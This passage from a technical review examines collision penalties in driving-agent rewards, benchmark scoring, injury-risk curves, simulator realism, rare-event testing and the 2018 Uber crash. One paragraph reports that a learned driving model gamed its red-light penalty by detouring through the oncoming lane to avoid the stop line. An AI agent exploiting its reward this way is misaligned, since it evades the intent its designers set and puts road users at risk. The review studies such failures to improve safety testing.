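This reward still fails the parked-car check, because crashing halfway earns about 49 points and staying parked earns none. The team keeps the final penalty small for the reason Knox and colleagues discuss, so that early in training the agent doesn't lose points for starting to drive. The design allows a different final penalty for each kind of infraction, so a developer could set a larger one for hitting people.

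Some recent rewards still have a single penalty. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) subtracts 500 points for each collision of any kind and 20 for each control step in the wrong lane, so 25 such steps cost as much as hitting a pedestrian. Others distinguish between people and vehicles, but not by much:

- The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving the road also costs 15.
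- Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, train cars, pedestrians and cyclists together in simulated traffic. A car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian.

In the example with the roadside object, if the penalty for hitting a car is 10 points and the acceptable risk is 3%, the first of these rules lowers the acceptable risk for a person to 2% and the second to 1.5%. Both rules treat hitting a person as worse than hitting a car, but only by a factor of 1.5 or 2, which is far less than the difference in harm between denting a bumper and killing someone.

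Another approach is to make the penalty grow with speed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a feasible way to account for severity. It also notes that a fixed penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other reward terms. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) includes a penalty that depends on the car's speed at impact as a fraction of its top speed.

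Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, subtract $C(1 + 0.1v)$ points for a collision at $v$ metres per second. They draw $C$ at random between 0 and 1 for each car, to create a mixture of careful and reckless drivers. A collision at 8 metres per second therefore subtracts at most 1.8 points, while reaching eight waypoints, which takes about 40 seconds of driving, adds 2. The crash also ends the drive, but a car that reaches eight waypoints and then crashes at that speed still scores higher than one that stays parked.

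The agent in that study isn't told the type of each object, because the perception system on the team's real car doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. The network can only infer an object's type from its size and speed. Still, the better of the team's two models hit just one pedestrian in its CARLA tests, when the pedestrian appeared on the road right in front of the car. An agent can rarely hit pedestrians simply because it avoids everything, so a good record isn't evidence that it has learned how bad hitting them would be.

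The same model also exploited a loophole in the red-light penalty, which applied only when the car crossed a stop line that covered its own lane. In an estimated 16% of the red-light violations the team inspected, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

Even a well-chosen penalty works only if the agent also estimates the chance of a collision correctly. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained agents in traffic made up of copies of themselves. Some had a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road, while others had extra terms such as comfort. Both kinds rarely caused collisions in traffic like that in training, but caused them more often among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model.

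### What a benchmark subtracts for hitting a person

The CARLA leaderboard ranks agents by driving score, which currently multiplies route completion by

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is a coefficient. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the coefficients in the table. The last column shows the resulting score for a completed route with one infraction.

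| Infraction | Coefficient | Route score |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.70 | 58.8 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.60 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80.0 |

The penalties are ranked sensibly, but the differences between them are small. Hitting a pedestrian loses only 12.5 more points than hitting a static object, and four missed stop signs lose as many points as hitting one pedestrian. The first pedestrian collision on a route deducts 50 points, the second about 17 and the third about 8. In the previous version, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each pedestrian collision halved the score, so two left 25 points instead of the current 33. The formula has no term for impact speed, so brushing against someone at walking pace carries the same penalty as hitting them at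 60 km/h.

A collision doesn't stop the run either. An agent that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, while one that stops for the pedestrian at 40% of the route and never moves again scores 40. Averaging over routes can also reverse a sensible ranking. Suppose one agent hits a pedestrian on one route in ten, another runs a red light on two routes in ten, and both are otherwise perfect. The first scores 95.0 and the second 94.3.

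These coefficients are adequate for ranking agents that seldom hit anyone, but they are a poor basis for teaching an agent how bad a collision is. A developer who uses the score as a reward passes its trade-offs on to the agent.

### How injury risk grows with impact speed

A penalty for severity needs a measure of severity, such as the risk of injury at a given impact speed. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup truck hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Their databases overrepresented severe crashes, so they weighted the cases to match national statistics. The risk of a serious or fatal injury reached 10% at an impact speed of 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. The risk of death reached 10% at 50 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h.

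For a pedestrian and vehicle with average characteristics, their formula for serious or fatal injury is

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.460 - 0.091(v - 42.8)}},$$

with $v$ in km/h. The next table compares the risks from their formulas with three kinds of collision penalty, each scaled to equal 1 at the lowest speed. The last row is the penalty from LeTS-Drive, which is proportional to $v^2 + 0.5$ with $v$ in metres per second.

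| | 4 m/s (14 km/h) | 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 16 m/s (58 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of serious or fatal injury | 5% | 15% | 40% | 71% |
| Risk of death | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4% | 19% |
| Serious or fatal risk, relative to 4 m/s | 1 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 15.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty of Sisask and colleagues | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| LeTS-Drive penalty | 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 15.5 |

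The LeTS-Drive penalty follows the risk of serious injury closely in this range, probably by coincidence. But it understates the growth in the risk of death, which is about 165 times as high at 16 metres per second as at 4. LeTS-Drive also applies the same penalty to static obstacles, so its agent would treat hitting a wall as being as bad as hitting a person.

The curve depends on the height of the vehicle's front end. Between 24 and 56 km/h, the risk of serious or fatal injury rises from 9% to 52% for a vehicle as tall at the front as a typical passenger car, and from 11% to 91% for one as tall as a typical pickup truck. A developer who trains one agent for several vehicles would need a different penalty for each. The study excluded everyone under 16, so its results can't be used to set a penalty for hitting children.

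Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all the terms of a reward in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. The injury curve gives a 10% risk of death at an impact speed of 50 km/h, so a collision at that speed costs about $1.2 million, not counting injuries. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving 3 seconds is worth 1.7 cents. Driving on is then justified only if the risk of hitting someone is below about one in 70 million, compared with 3% in the first example. An agent can't learn to recognise such a small risk from its own crashes, because it would need hundreds of millions of similar encounters. Developers who choose a realistic penalty therefore also need another way to teach caution.

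### How to test for severity

To find out whether an agent distinguishes severe collisions from minor ones, a tester has to keep the probability of a collision the same and change only the harm it would cause. Comparing the agent's behaviour near a person and near a cone isn't enough, because people move more. The agent may slow down for the person only because it expects her to step out.

If the tester can train the agent, one solution is to make a person-sized wheeled bin enter the road as often as pedestrians do, and along the same paths. After training, the tester presents both at the kerb. An agent that has learned about harm should have a lower expected return near the pedestrian than near the bin, brake earlier and leave more room. Before making this comparison, the tester should use counterfactual pairs to confirm that the agent detects both. Repeating the comparison at several speeds,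 with the distances adjusted so that the agent hits the object equally often at each speed, would show whether the agent takes impact speed into account.

A tester can't control what a released model learned about people and bins, but can present it with collisions it can no longer avoid. The chance of a collision is then 100%, whatever is in the way. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) and someone steps out 10 metres ahead. Even if the car brakes immediately at 8 m/s², it needs more than 12 metres to stop. Braking still lowers the impact speed to 6 metres per second (22 km/h), which reduces the risk of serious or fatal injury from 56% to 8%.

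An agent with a fixed penalty gains nothing from braking in this unavoidable crash, because it loses the same number of points at either impact speed. If it earns points for speed until impact, it gains by not braking. Under the penalty of Sisask and colleagues with $C = 1$, braking reduces the loss from 2.4 points to 1.6. Testers often discard unavoidable crashes because they don't show that the agent was at fault, but these scenes are well suited to testing whether the agent grasps severity.

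A tester can also make the agent choose which of two obstacles to hit when the car is too close to avoid both, for example a person in the lane or a row of bins on the shoulder. The table shows what agents that have perfectly learned different penalties should do.

| Penalty in training | Person or bin, equal risk | Person too close to avoid | Person ahead, bins to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every collision | equal caution | no gain from braking | no preference |
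| Larger for people | more caution near the person | no gain from braking | hits the bins |
| Larger at higher speed | equal caution | brakes | brakes, no preference |
| Larger for people and at higher speed | more caution near the person | brakes | brakes and hits the bins |

Real agents will be harder to interpret, because one with a fixed collision penalty may still brake in an unavoidable crash if braking helped in similar scenes where it could stop. The tester should therefore compare how the agent brakes for a person and for a bin, not just check whether it brakes. Many models trained by imitation don't output an expected return, so the tester has only their braking and choice of path as evidence.

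### Studies that include severity

Some engineers write collision severity directly into the software. The motion planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) defines risk as expected collision severity, which it calculates from a severity function and the probabilities of the other road user's possible positions, headings and speeds. An engineer can inspect that function to see what severity the planner assigns to a given collision. A network that turns camera images into a path has no such function, so a tester has to infer how it weighs severity from its behaviour.

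Work by Chen and colleagues provides some evidence that a learner can learn about the severity of a collision if its reward includes it. They trained one simulated adversarial pedestrian with a flat reward of 3,000 points for any collision and another with a reward that grew with the momentum of the impact. The first pedestrian's momentum changed by an average of 286 kg·m/s in a collision and the second's by 474. Just before the impact, the second turned to meet the car head-on. The two rewards also differed in other ways, so the momentum term may not explain the whole difference. The study provides little evidence about learned driving agents, because the car followed a simple rule of braking when the pedestrian came within 10 metres.

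None of the tests discussed so far varies the harm while keeping the collision risk fixed for a driving model from 2025 or 2026, although someone may have run such a test. The closest is the insertion test by Theodoridis and colleagues, who placed pedestrians and stationary cars at the same points on the road. A car fills more of the lane than a person, so the collision risk differed, and the test measured whether the models reacted at all. These tests therefore give no direct evidence about whether current models treat hitting a person as worse than hitting an object.

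## How far can a simulated result be trusted on the road?

When a driving agent hits a pedestrian in a simulator, a tester needs to know whether the scene was realistic enough to suggest that the agent could also do so on a real street. The tester also needs to know how often such scenes occur in real traffic and whether the test included enough of them to measure a rare failure.

An unrealistic simulator can mislead engineers, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026). If it is less hazardous than the road, it hides real failures and creates false confidence. It can also produce failures that wouldn't occur on the road, so engineers waste time on false alarms.

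False alarms can outnumber real failures even in a fairly good simulator. Suppose an agent would fail in 10 of 1,000 real scenes. The simulator reproduces 8 of these failures, but also makes the agent fail in 5% of the other 990 scenes, which adds about 50 false alarms. Only 8 of the 58 simulated failures, or 14%, would also happen on the road. A search for failures can raise the share of false alarms because it favours any scene in which the agent crashes, including scenes where a simulator error causes the crash.

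The table compares the three main types of simulator.

| | Hand-built simulator | Scene reconstructed from recordings | Generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| How pedestrians move | by script or learned model | usually as recorded | as the tester or another program specifies |
| Whether they react to the car | only if someone programmed or trained them to | not in a replay | only if the program that moves them reacts |
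| What the agent sees | computer graphics | near-photographs, if the car stays close to the recorded route | video that resembles camera footage but gets worse in long runs |

### Hand-built simulators

In CARLA and similar simulators, developers build the streets, vehicles and pedestrians as 3D models and write the rules for how they move. A script can send the same pedestrian into the road at the same moment for every agent, which makes the agents easy to compare. But the pedestrian won't step back from an approaching car unless a developer has programmed that reaction.

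CARLA's images look unlike real camera footage, so a model trained on photographs may fail there because the images are unfamiliar. Results can also mislead when the simulator gives an agent better information than a real car would have. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) deals with agents that learn to drive in CARLA from a bird's-eye map of 192 by 192 cells with 14 layers. The simulator fills in this map completely, whereas a real car has to build it from sensors that can't see everything. If the complete map includes a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, the agent can pass a test that it would fail on the road. Rupprecht and colleagues' agent had a similar advantage because its simulator labelled every person correctly.

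*Sim2Real-AD* notes that a real car also responds differently from a simulated one to the same command, because the two differ in wheelbase, steering ratio, tyres and control delays. At 8 metres per second, an extra 0.2-second delay before the brakes respond carries the car 1.6 metres further, which is almost all of the 2-metre margin in the first section's crossing. In the paper's tests, the CARLA agent performed much worse than the adapted system when it was given a real vehicle's observations without any adaptation.

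### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

HUGSIM, in which Löwens and colleagues tested a planner without current images, builds its scenes from recorded drives. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software can render these blobs from new viewpoints, so the agent sees something close to a photograph even when it strays slightly from the recorded path.

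Reconstructed images break down when the car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera recorded what was there. Waymo (2026) gives this as a reason for generating video instead. The company is promoting its own alternative, but the problem does follow from how reconstruction works. It especially affects hazard tests, because an agent that swerves around a pedestrian leaves the recorded route just when the tester most wants to see how it behaves.

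Replayed pedestrians and cars follow their recorded movements and don't react to the agent. This can cause a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out at her recorded time in front of an agent that approaches more slowly than the human driver did, or when a car runs into an agent that sets off late. It can also hide a failure, because a pedestrian will keep out of the way of an agent that drives exactly where the human did, even if the agent would have handled someone less careful badly. *DriveE2E* lists this lack of reaction as the main limitation of its approach.

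HUGSIM also offers adversarial vehicles and vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which doesn't make pedestrians react.

*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the effect of the images from that of the traffic. The researchers trained a teacher policy, which receives the exact positions of roads and other road users, by having it drive among copies of itself for more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres. They then trained a camera-based policy to make the same decisions, and tested both in 88 HUGSIM scenarios. ECO and LTF are earlier camera-based systems. Scores run from 0 to 1.

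| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, exact positions | 0.780 | 0.497 | 0.639 | 0.185 | 0.520 |
| TerraTransfer, camera | 0.769 | 0.501 | 0.560 | 0.150 | 0.490 |
| ECO, camera | 0.764 | 0.416 | 0.405 | 0.255 | 0.452 |
| LTF, camera | 0.634 | 0.391 | 0.289 | 0.098 | 0.360 |

Replacing exact positions with camera images lowered the overall score by just 0.03, so unrealistic images can't explain most of the points the camera policy lost. The traffic explains some of them. In the Extreme scenarios, other vehicles may try to hit the agent, and some pass through other cars on the way. Xiong and colleagues report that their policy responds cautiously and often fails to finish the route, which lowers its score. A developer who tuned an agent to do better in these scenarios might make it worse on real roads. (The comparison with ECO and LTF is also inexact,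 because the team had to redefine two parts of the score for a policy that chooses one action at a time.)

These scores are weak evidence of how well the policy handles pedestrians. The teacher's training simulator contained some pedestrians, but despite the billions of simulated kilometres, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the policy had limited exposure to traffic with pedestrians and cyclists. It also had incomplete support for junctions with traffic lights.

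A planner's unfamiliarity with the simulator can also be mistaken for poor driving ability. Gao and colleagues tested four planners in AlpaSim, another reconstruction-based simulator, and found that planners not trained there failed at least half of the scenes. They caution that these results reflect the change of simulator as much as the planners' ability. In every model without closed-loop training, failures from lateral errors were 2.5 to 3.8 times as common as front collisions. A tester interested in hazards should therefore count front collisions separately.

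### Generated video

A world model that generates video can show views that no camera recorded. Waymo built its version on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and adapted it to produce camera images and lidar measurements for its own sensors. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

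Engineers can place a distracted pedestrian in front of the car, but Waymo doesn't explain whether pedestrians react by themselves when the car does something unexpected. Waymo describes the generated images as highly realistic but acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations. It gives no figures on how closely its cars' behaviour in generated scenes matches their behaviour on the road.

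*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a similar system in more detail. Its model generates the next images from the map, the car's position, the positions of obstacles and a view rendered from a 3D reconstruction of the scene. The rendered view keeps buildings and lane markings in place over time. The model determines what a pedestrian looks like, but whether she reacts depends on the program that supplies her position.

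Generated images become less realistic as videos get longer and include more cameras. Xiaomi measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. With six cameras, the distance was 19.6 for 21-frame videos and 58.9 for 211-frame videos. With one camera, it was 12.1 and 25.6 for the same lengths. Many driving agents use several cameras, so their input would be less realistic than the single-camera results suggest.

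The training data also contained few of the situations needed for a hazard test. Captions described 97.7% of the driving clips as having few or no people. About 78,000 of some 12.6 million clips (0.6%) were specially collected to show collisions and other rare physical events, and the last training stage didn't include these. The model may therefore simulate a pedestrian stepping off a crowded pavement less reliably than an ordinary drive, though Xiaomi did not test this separately.

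### Do simulated failures happen in real cars?

Even if a simulator's images are realistic, an agent may fail in different situations on the road than it does in the simulator. Checking this requires testing the same agent in both.

Xiaomi compared results from generated video with real-car tests, using six versions of its driving policy and two kinds of fault, hazardous lane changes and late braking. It reports that the versions ranked the same in both, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The correlations are presumably negative because one measure rises with better driving and the other with more faults.

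With only six versions, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, from about −0.24 to −0.99 for lane changes and from −0.09 to −0.98 for late braking. The correlation also measures only relative performance, so it would be the same if the simulator produced ten times as many late-braking events as the road for every version. The result supports using the simulator to choose between versions of Xiaomi's policy, but not using it to predict how often a version will fail. Neither fault specifically concerns pedestrians.

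In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and real results for individual scenarios. They simulated a pedestrian crossing in front of a car, then repeated some of the scenarios on a test track with a real car and a dummy. About 60% of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than 90% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe there. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing what to test on the track, although many of the dangers it predicted did not occur. The team ran few track tests, and the car used Baidu's Apollo, a system with separate parts for perception and planning. An end-to-end network may be more sensitive to small differences between simulated and real images.

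Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies on the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Most were attempts to reduce it, usually by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 reported more than one type of measurement, such as image quality together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. Even these don't establish which differences between simulation and reality change the outcome of a test. For example, an agent might respond correctly to a pedestrian whose clothes are badly drawn, but miss her because of a barely visible difference in image noise.

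### Why open-loop and closed-loop scores diverge

An open-loop test on real photographs avoids most problems with images, but a high score often doesn't carry over to closed-loop driving. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes.

One cause of the lost performance is that the images differ from those in training. The team trained a small network to convert the features a model extracts from unfamiliar images into features like those from its training images. This recovered much of the lost performance, so they consider this cause largely fixable.

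They consider the other cause more fundamental. Open-loop training and scoring treat a plan as if the car will carry out all of it, but in closed-loop driving the car follows only the beginning of a plan before making a new one. If a model plans four seconds ahead but replans every half second, a 16-second drive depends on 32 consecutive plans. If each plan independently had a 1% chance of a serious error, 72% of drives would be free of such errors. At 2%, only 52% would be. Open-loop scores of 99% and 98% can hide this difference. In the team's tests, the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the drive lasted longer than the planning horizon.

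The next table gives closed-loop driving scores out of 100 for three models trained on NAVSIM. The adaptation corrects the image features and chooses among the model's candidate plans by a different rule, which ignores estimates beyond the planning horizon. It also keeps the previous plan unless a new one scores higher.

| Model | Reacting vehicles | Adversarial vehicles | Reacting, adapted | Adversarial, adapted |
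|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 45.3 | 38.7 | 62.7 | 55.0 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 31.9 | 28.2 | 54.0 | 47.6 |
| RAP | 60.0 | 51.8 | 79.1 | 65.9 |

The adaptation raised every score by 14 to 22 points without retraining the planners, so they had often proposed a better plan than the one they chose. DiffusionDriveV2 scored lowest of the three, although it had the lowest pedestrian collision rate in the open-loop test by Yang, Huang and colleagues. These results are compatible because, with reacting vehicles, DiffusionDriveV2 scored 94.6 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions but completed only 46% of its routes on average. A low driving score in BridgeSim is therefore mainly evidence that a planner has trouble making progress, rather than that it fails to notice hazards.

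Open-loop scores sometimes predict closed-loop performance fairly well. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight methods on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between open-loop and closed-loop scores when the open-loop score included safety. With only eight methods, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.5. The paper also cites work by a Waymo team, in which open-loop error was a good predictor of closed-loop failure rates within one family of models but not across different designs. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that DrivoR, which had the best NAVSIM score of their six models, came no higher than third on any closed-loop benchmark.

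An open-loop score may therefore be good enough to compare successive versions of the same model, but using it to choose between different designs is risky. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends backing any strong claim with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

### How realistic is a distracted pedestrian?

An otherwise perfect simulator would still give misleading results if its simulated people behaved unrealistically. Real pedestrians using phones behave less safely than other pedestrians, but usually not as unsafely as the distracted pedestrians in Rupprecht and colleagues' simulator.

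In *Impact of Social and Technological Distraction on Pedestrian Crossing Behaviour*, Thompson, Rivara and colleagues (2013) observed 1,102 people crossing at 20 intersections in Seattle. The 7.3% who were texting took 1.87 seconds (18%) longer to cross and were 3.9 times as likely as undistracted pedestrians to do something unsafe, such as disobeying the lights or failing to look both ways. The observations are more than a decade old, so phone use may have changed since.

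To be realistic, a simulated pedestrian using a phone should walk more slowly and look around less. Crossing a 3.5-metre lane takes 2.5 seconds at 1.4 metres per second. Taking 18% longer adds almost half a second, during which a car approaching at 8 metres per second travels about 3.6 metres.

The Seattle study did not measure how people responded to a car that was about to hit them. *Distraction and Pedestrian Safety* (Schwebel, Stavrinos and colleagues, 2012) came closer. In that study, 138 students crossed a virtual street, and those who were texting or listening to music were hit more often than undistracted students. All the distracted groups, including those talking on the phone, looked away from the street more. However, people may take more risks on a virtual street, where a collision can't hurt them.

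These findings make it reasonable to test the agent with distracted pedestrians, but they don't support assuming that a pedestrian with a phone never looks up. With the model by Kremer and colleagues, a tester could instead use observations of real crossings to decide how common each level of attention should be.

### What a clean record rules out

The bound calculated earlier for 16 samples without an endangered pedestrian also works for $n$ independent crossings without a collision. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence is

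$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a simulated car has no failures in n independently sampled crossings, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean crossings, the tester can exclude only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a car that drives through 500 crossings a day could still hit someone every other day on average. A single failure in the 3,000 crossings raises the bound to about 1 in 630.

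The crossings must also resemble real traffic and be independent. If a tester makes 3,000 runs by changing the weather and the colour of the pedestrian's coat at 30 junctions, the agent's behaviour may depend mostly on the junction. The runs would then provide evidence closer to that of 30 independent crossings than 3,000. If an agent passed all 88 of HUGSIM's scenarios and they were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 3.4%. The scenarios aren't independent, because they come from only a few routes.

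Road testing has the same problem on a larger scale. In the United States, about 1.2 people die in traffic per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate is lower, a developer would need about 250 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026. A new version of the software may also behave differently from the one that drove those miles.

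### Testing the rare case more often

A tester can learn more from the same number of runs by including more dangerous crossings than real traffic does and then correcting for it. This is called *importance sampling*. If a scene $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ in the test, each failure in that scene counts $p(x)/q(x)$. The estimated failure rate after $n$ runs is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, F_i,$$

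where $F_i$ is 1 if the agent fails in run $i$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that in 1 of 10,000 real crossings, a distracted person steps out without looking. The tester includes such a person in half of 1,000 runs and weights each failure in those runs by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the agent fails in 50 of those runs and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 crossings. If distracted people appeared only as often as they do in real traffic, the tester would need about 5 million runs to see 50 failures.

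The other 500 runs are ordinary crossings, which make up almost all of real traffic but only half of the test, so a failure in one of them counts as two. A single such failure would raise the estimate to about 1 in 500. Even 500 clean runs only show that the agent fails in fewer than 0.6% of ordinary crossings. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 is therefore a good measure of the danger from distracted people but not of the total danger. To bound the total, the tester also needs a very large number of ordinary runs.

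The result also depends directly on the assumed 1 in 10,000. The next table shows how the same 50 failures lead to different conclusions.

| Real crossings with a distracted person | Each failure counts | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00002 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the assumption is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the estimate, and more simulation can't correct it. The definition of "distracted" matters just as much. A tester who took the 7.3% of Seattle pedestrians who were texting as the real share of distracted pedestrians would get a failure rate of about 1 in 140 crossings. That rate would be wrong because it combines figures for two different groups: how often people text, and how often the agent hits people who never look up.

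Estimating the true share to within about 20% takes around 100 recorded cases. If it is 1 in 10,000, that means watching about a million crossings and judging in each one whether the person looked.

### Letting an algorithm choose the tests

The tester in this example already knew that distracted people were dangerous. Uesato and colleagues developed a method for cases where the dangerous conditions are unknown. They train a network to predict the probability of failure $f(x)$ from the starting conditions, then run the more dangerous conditions more often. To keep the uncertainty of the estimate as small as possible, the tester should choose

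$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

In the crossing example, the agent failed in 10% of the runs with a distracted person. If it failed in one in a billion ordinary crossings, it would be best to split the runs equally between the two kinds of crossing. If it failed in one in ten million, only about 9% of the runs should include a distracted person.

A good agent fails too rarely for the network to learn from its failures alone, so Uesato and colleagues also train the network on failures of weaker versions of the agent, saved earlier in training. This works if the finished agent still has trouble in some of the same situations. They report that, for a simulated car and humanoid, the method found failures and estimated failure rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

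If the network wrongly rates a situation as safe, the test will almost never include it. The estimated failure rate is correct on average across many tests, but a single test will usually miss these failures and give a rate that is too low. One precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs from ordinary traffic. Every situation is then at least a tenth as common in the test as on the road, so no failure can have a weight above 10 in the estimate.

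O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system, including its learned perception, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*. They modelled normal highway traffic from recordings of human drivers. Their method repeatedly shifted the simulated traffic towards conditions that had led to dangerous situations, and weighted the results to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. The method was 2 to 20 times as efficient as random simulation.

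Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) report far larger gains in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained simulated vehicles to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. Such vehicles learn almost nothing from the harmless moments that make up most traffic, so the team removed those moments from the training data and connected the critical ones that remained. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as in normal simulated traffic, while the weights kept the estimated crash rate correct on average.

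The team also drove a real automated car on test tracks among these simulated vehicles. Using a real car removed the uncertainty about brakes and tyres, but the other vehicles weren't physically there, so the tests did not show whether the car's sensors would have detected them.

The crash rates from all these methods apply to the traffic model that supplies $p(x)$. *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) tried to make that model more accurate by training simulated vehicles to reproduce both normal driving and the frequency, type and severity of real crashes. Some newer tools leave out this step. *DreamTest*, for example, counts how many failures a search finds. That count is useful for comparing search methods, but a developer can't convert it into a failure rate on the road without the probability of each scene in real traffic.

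## What part do these tests play before deployment?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reconstructed what the software did in those seconds.

Uber's system had separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, unlike the single networks in most of the tests described above. But it had a similar weakness to Rupprecht and colleagues' agent, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

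### How the software misjudged a pedestrian

The software assigned each object to a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave objects of unknown type no goal and assumed they would stay where they were.

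The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their measured movement and only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians, which it never did with Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
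| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped by braking at 4 m/s². By the time the software predicted the collision, the car was about 22 metres away and needed to brake at 8.4 m/s², more than the software's limit of 7 m/s².

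The software then withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. But the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the impact.

After the delay, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

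Braking at 7 m/s² over the last 22 metres would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. On Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, this would have lowered the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 80% to 14%.

### Which tests could have exposed the flaws

Ordinary road testing had not revealed the problem, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber had recorded in autonomous mode at all its test sites, the car never hit a pedestrian. Few people walked near the crash site. The city counted 66 pedestrians there in one day, and the NTSB thinks a nearby concert made that count higher than usual.

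A closed-loop counterfactual pair could have exposed the flaw. Both scenes would show a person pushing a bicycle across the road, but only one would have a crosswalk. The simulator would also have to reproduce the sensor data, so that the software had to classify the person itself. If the simulator had supplied the correct class, as Rupprecht and colleagues' did, the software might have tracked the person continuously and passed.

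Adaptive stress testing, as Koren and colleagues set it up, could have missed the flaw for the same reason. Their solver could add errors to the pedestrian's measured position and velocity but could not change how she was classified. If a tester let the solver change the classification for a small penalty, the search would have a good chance of finding that a few such changes make the software lose track of where a person is going.

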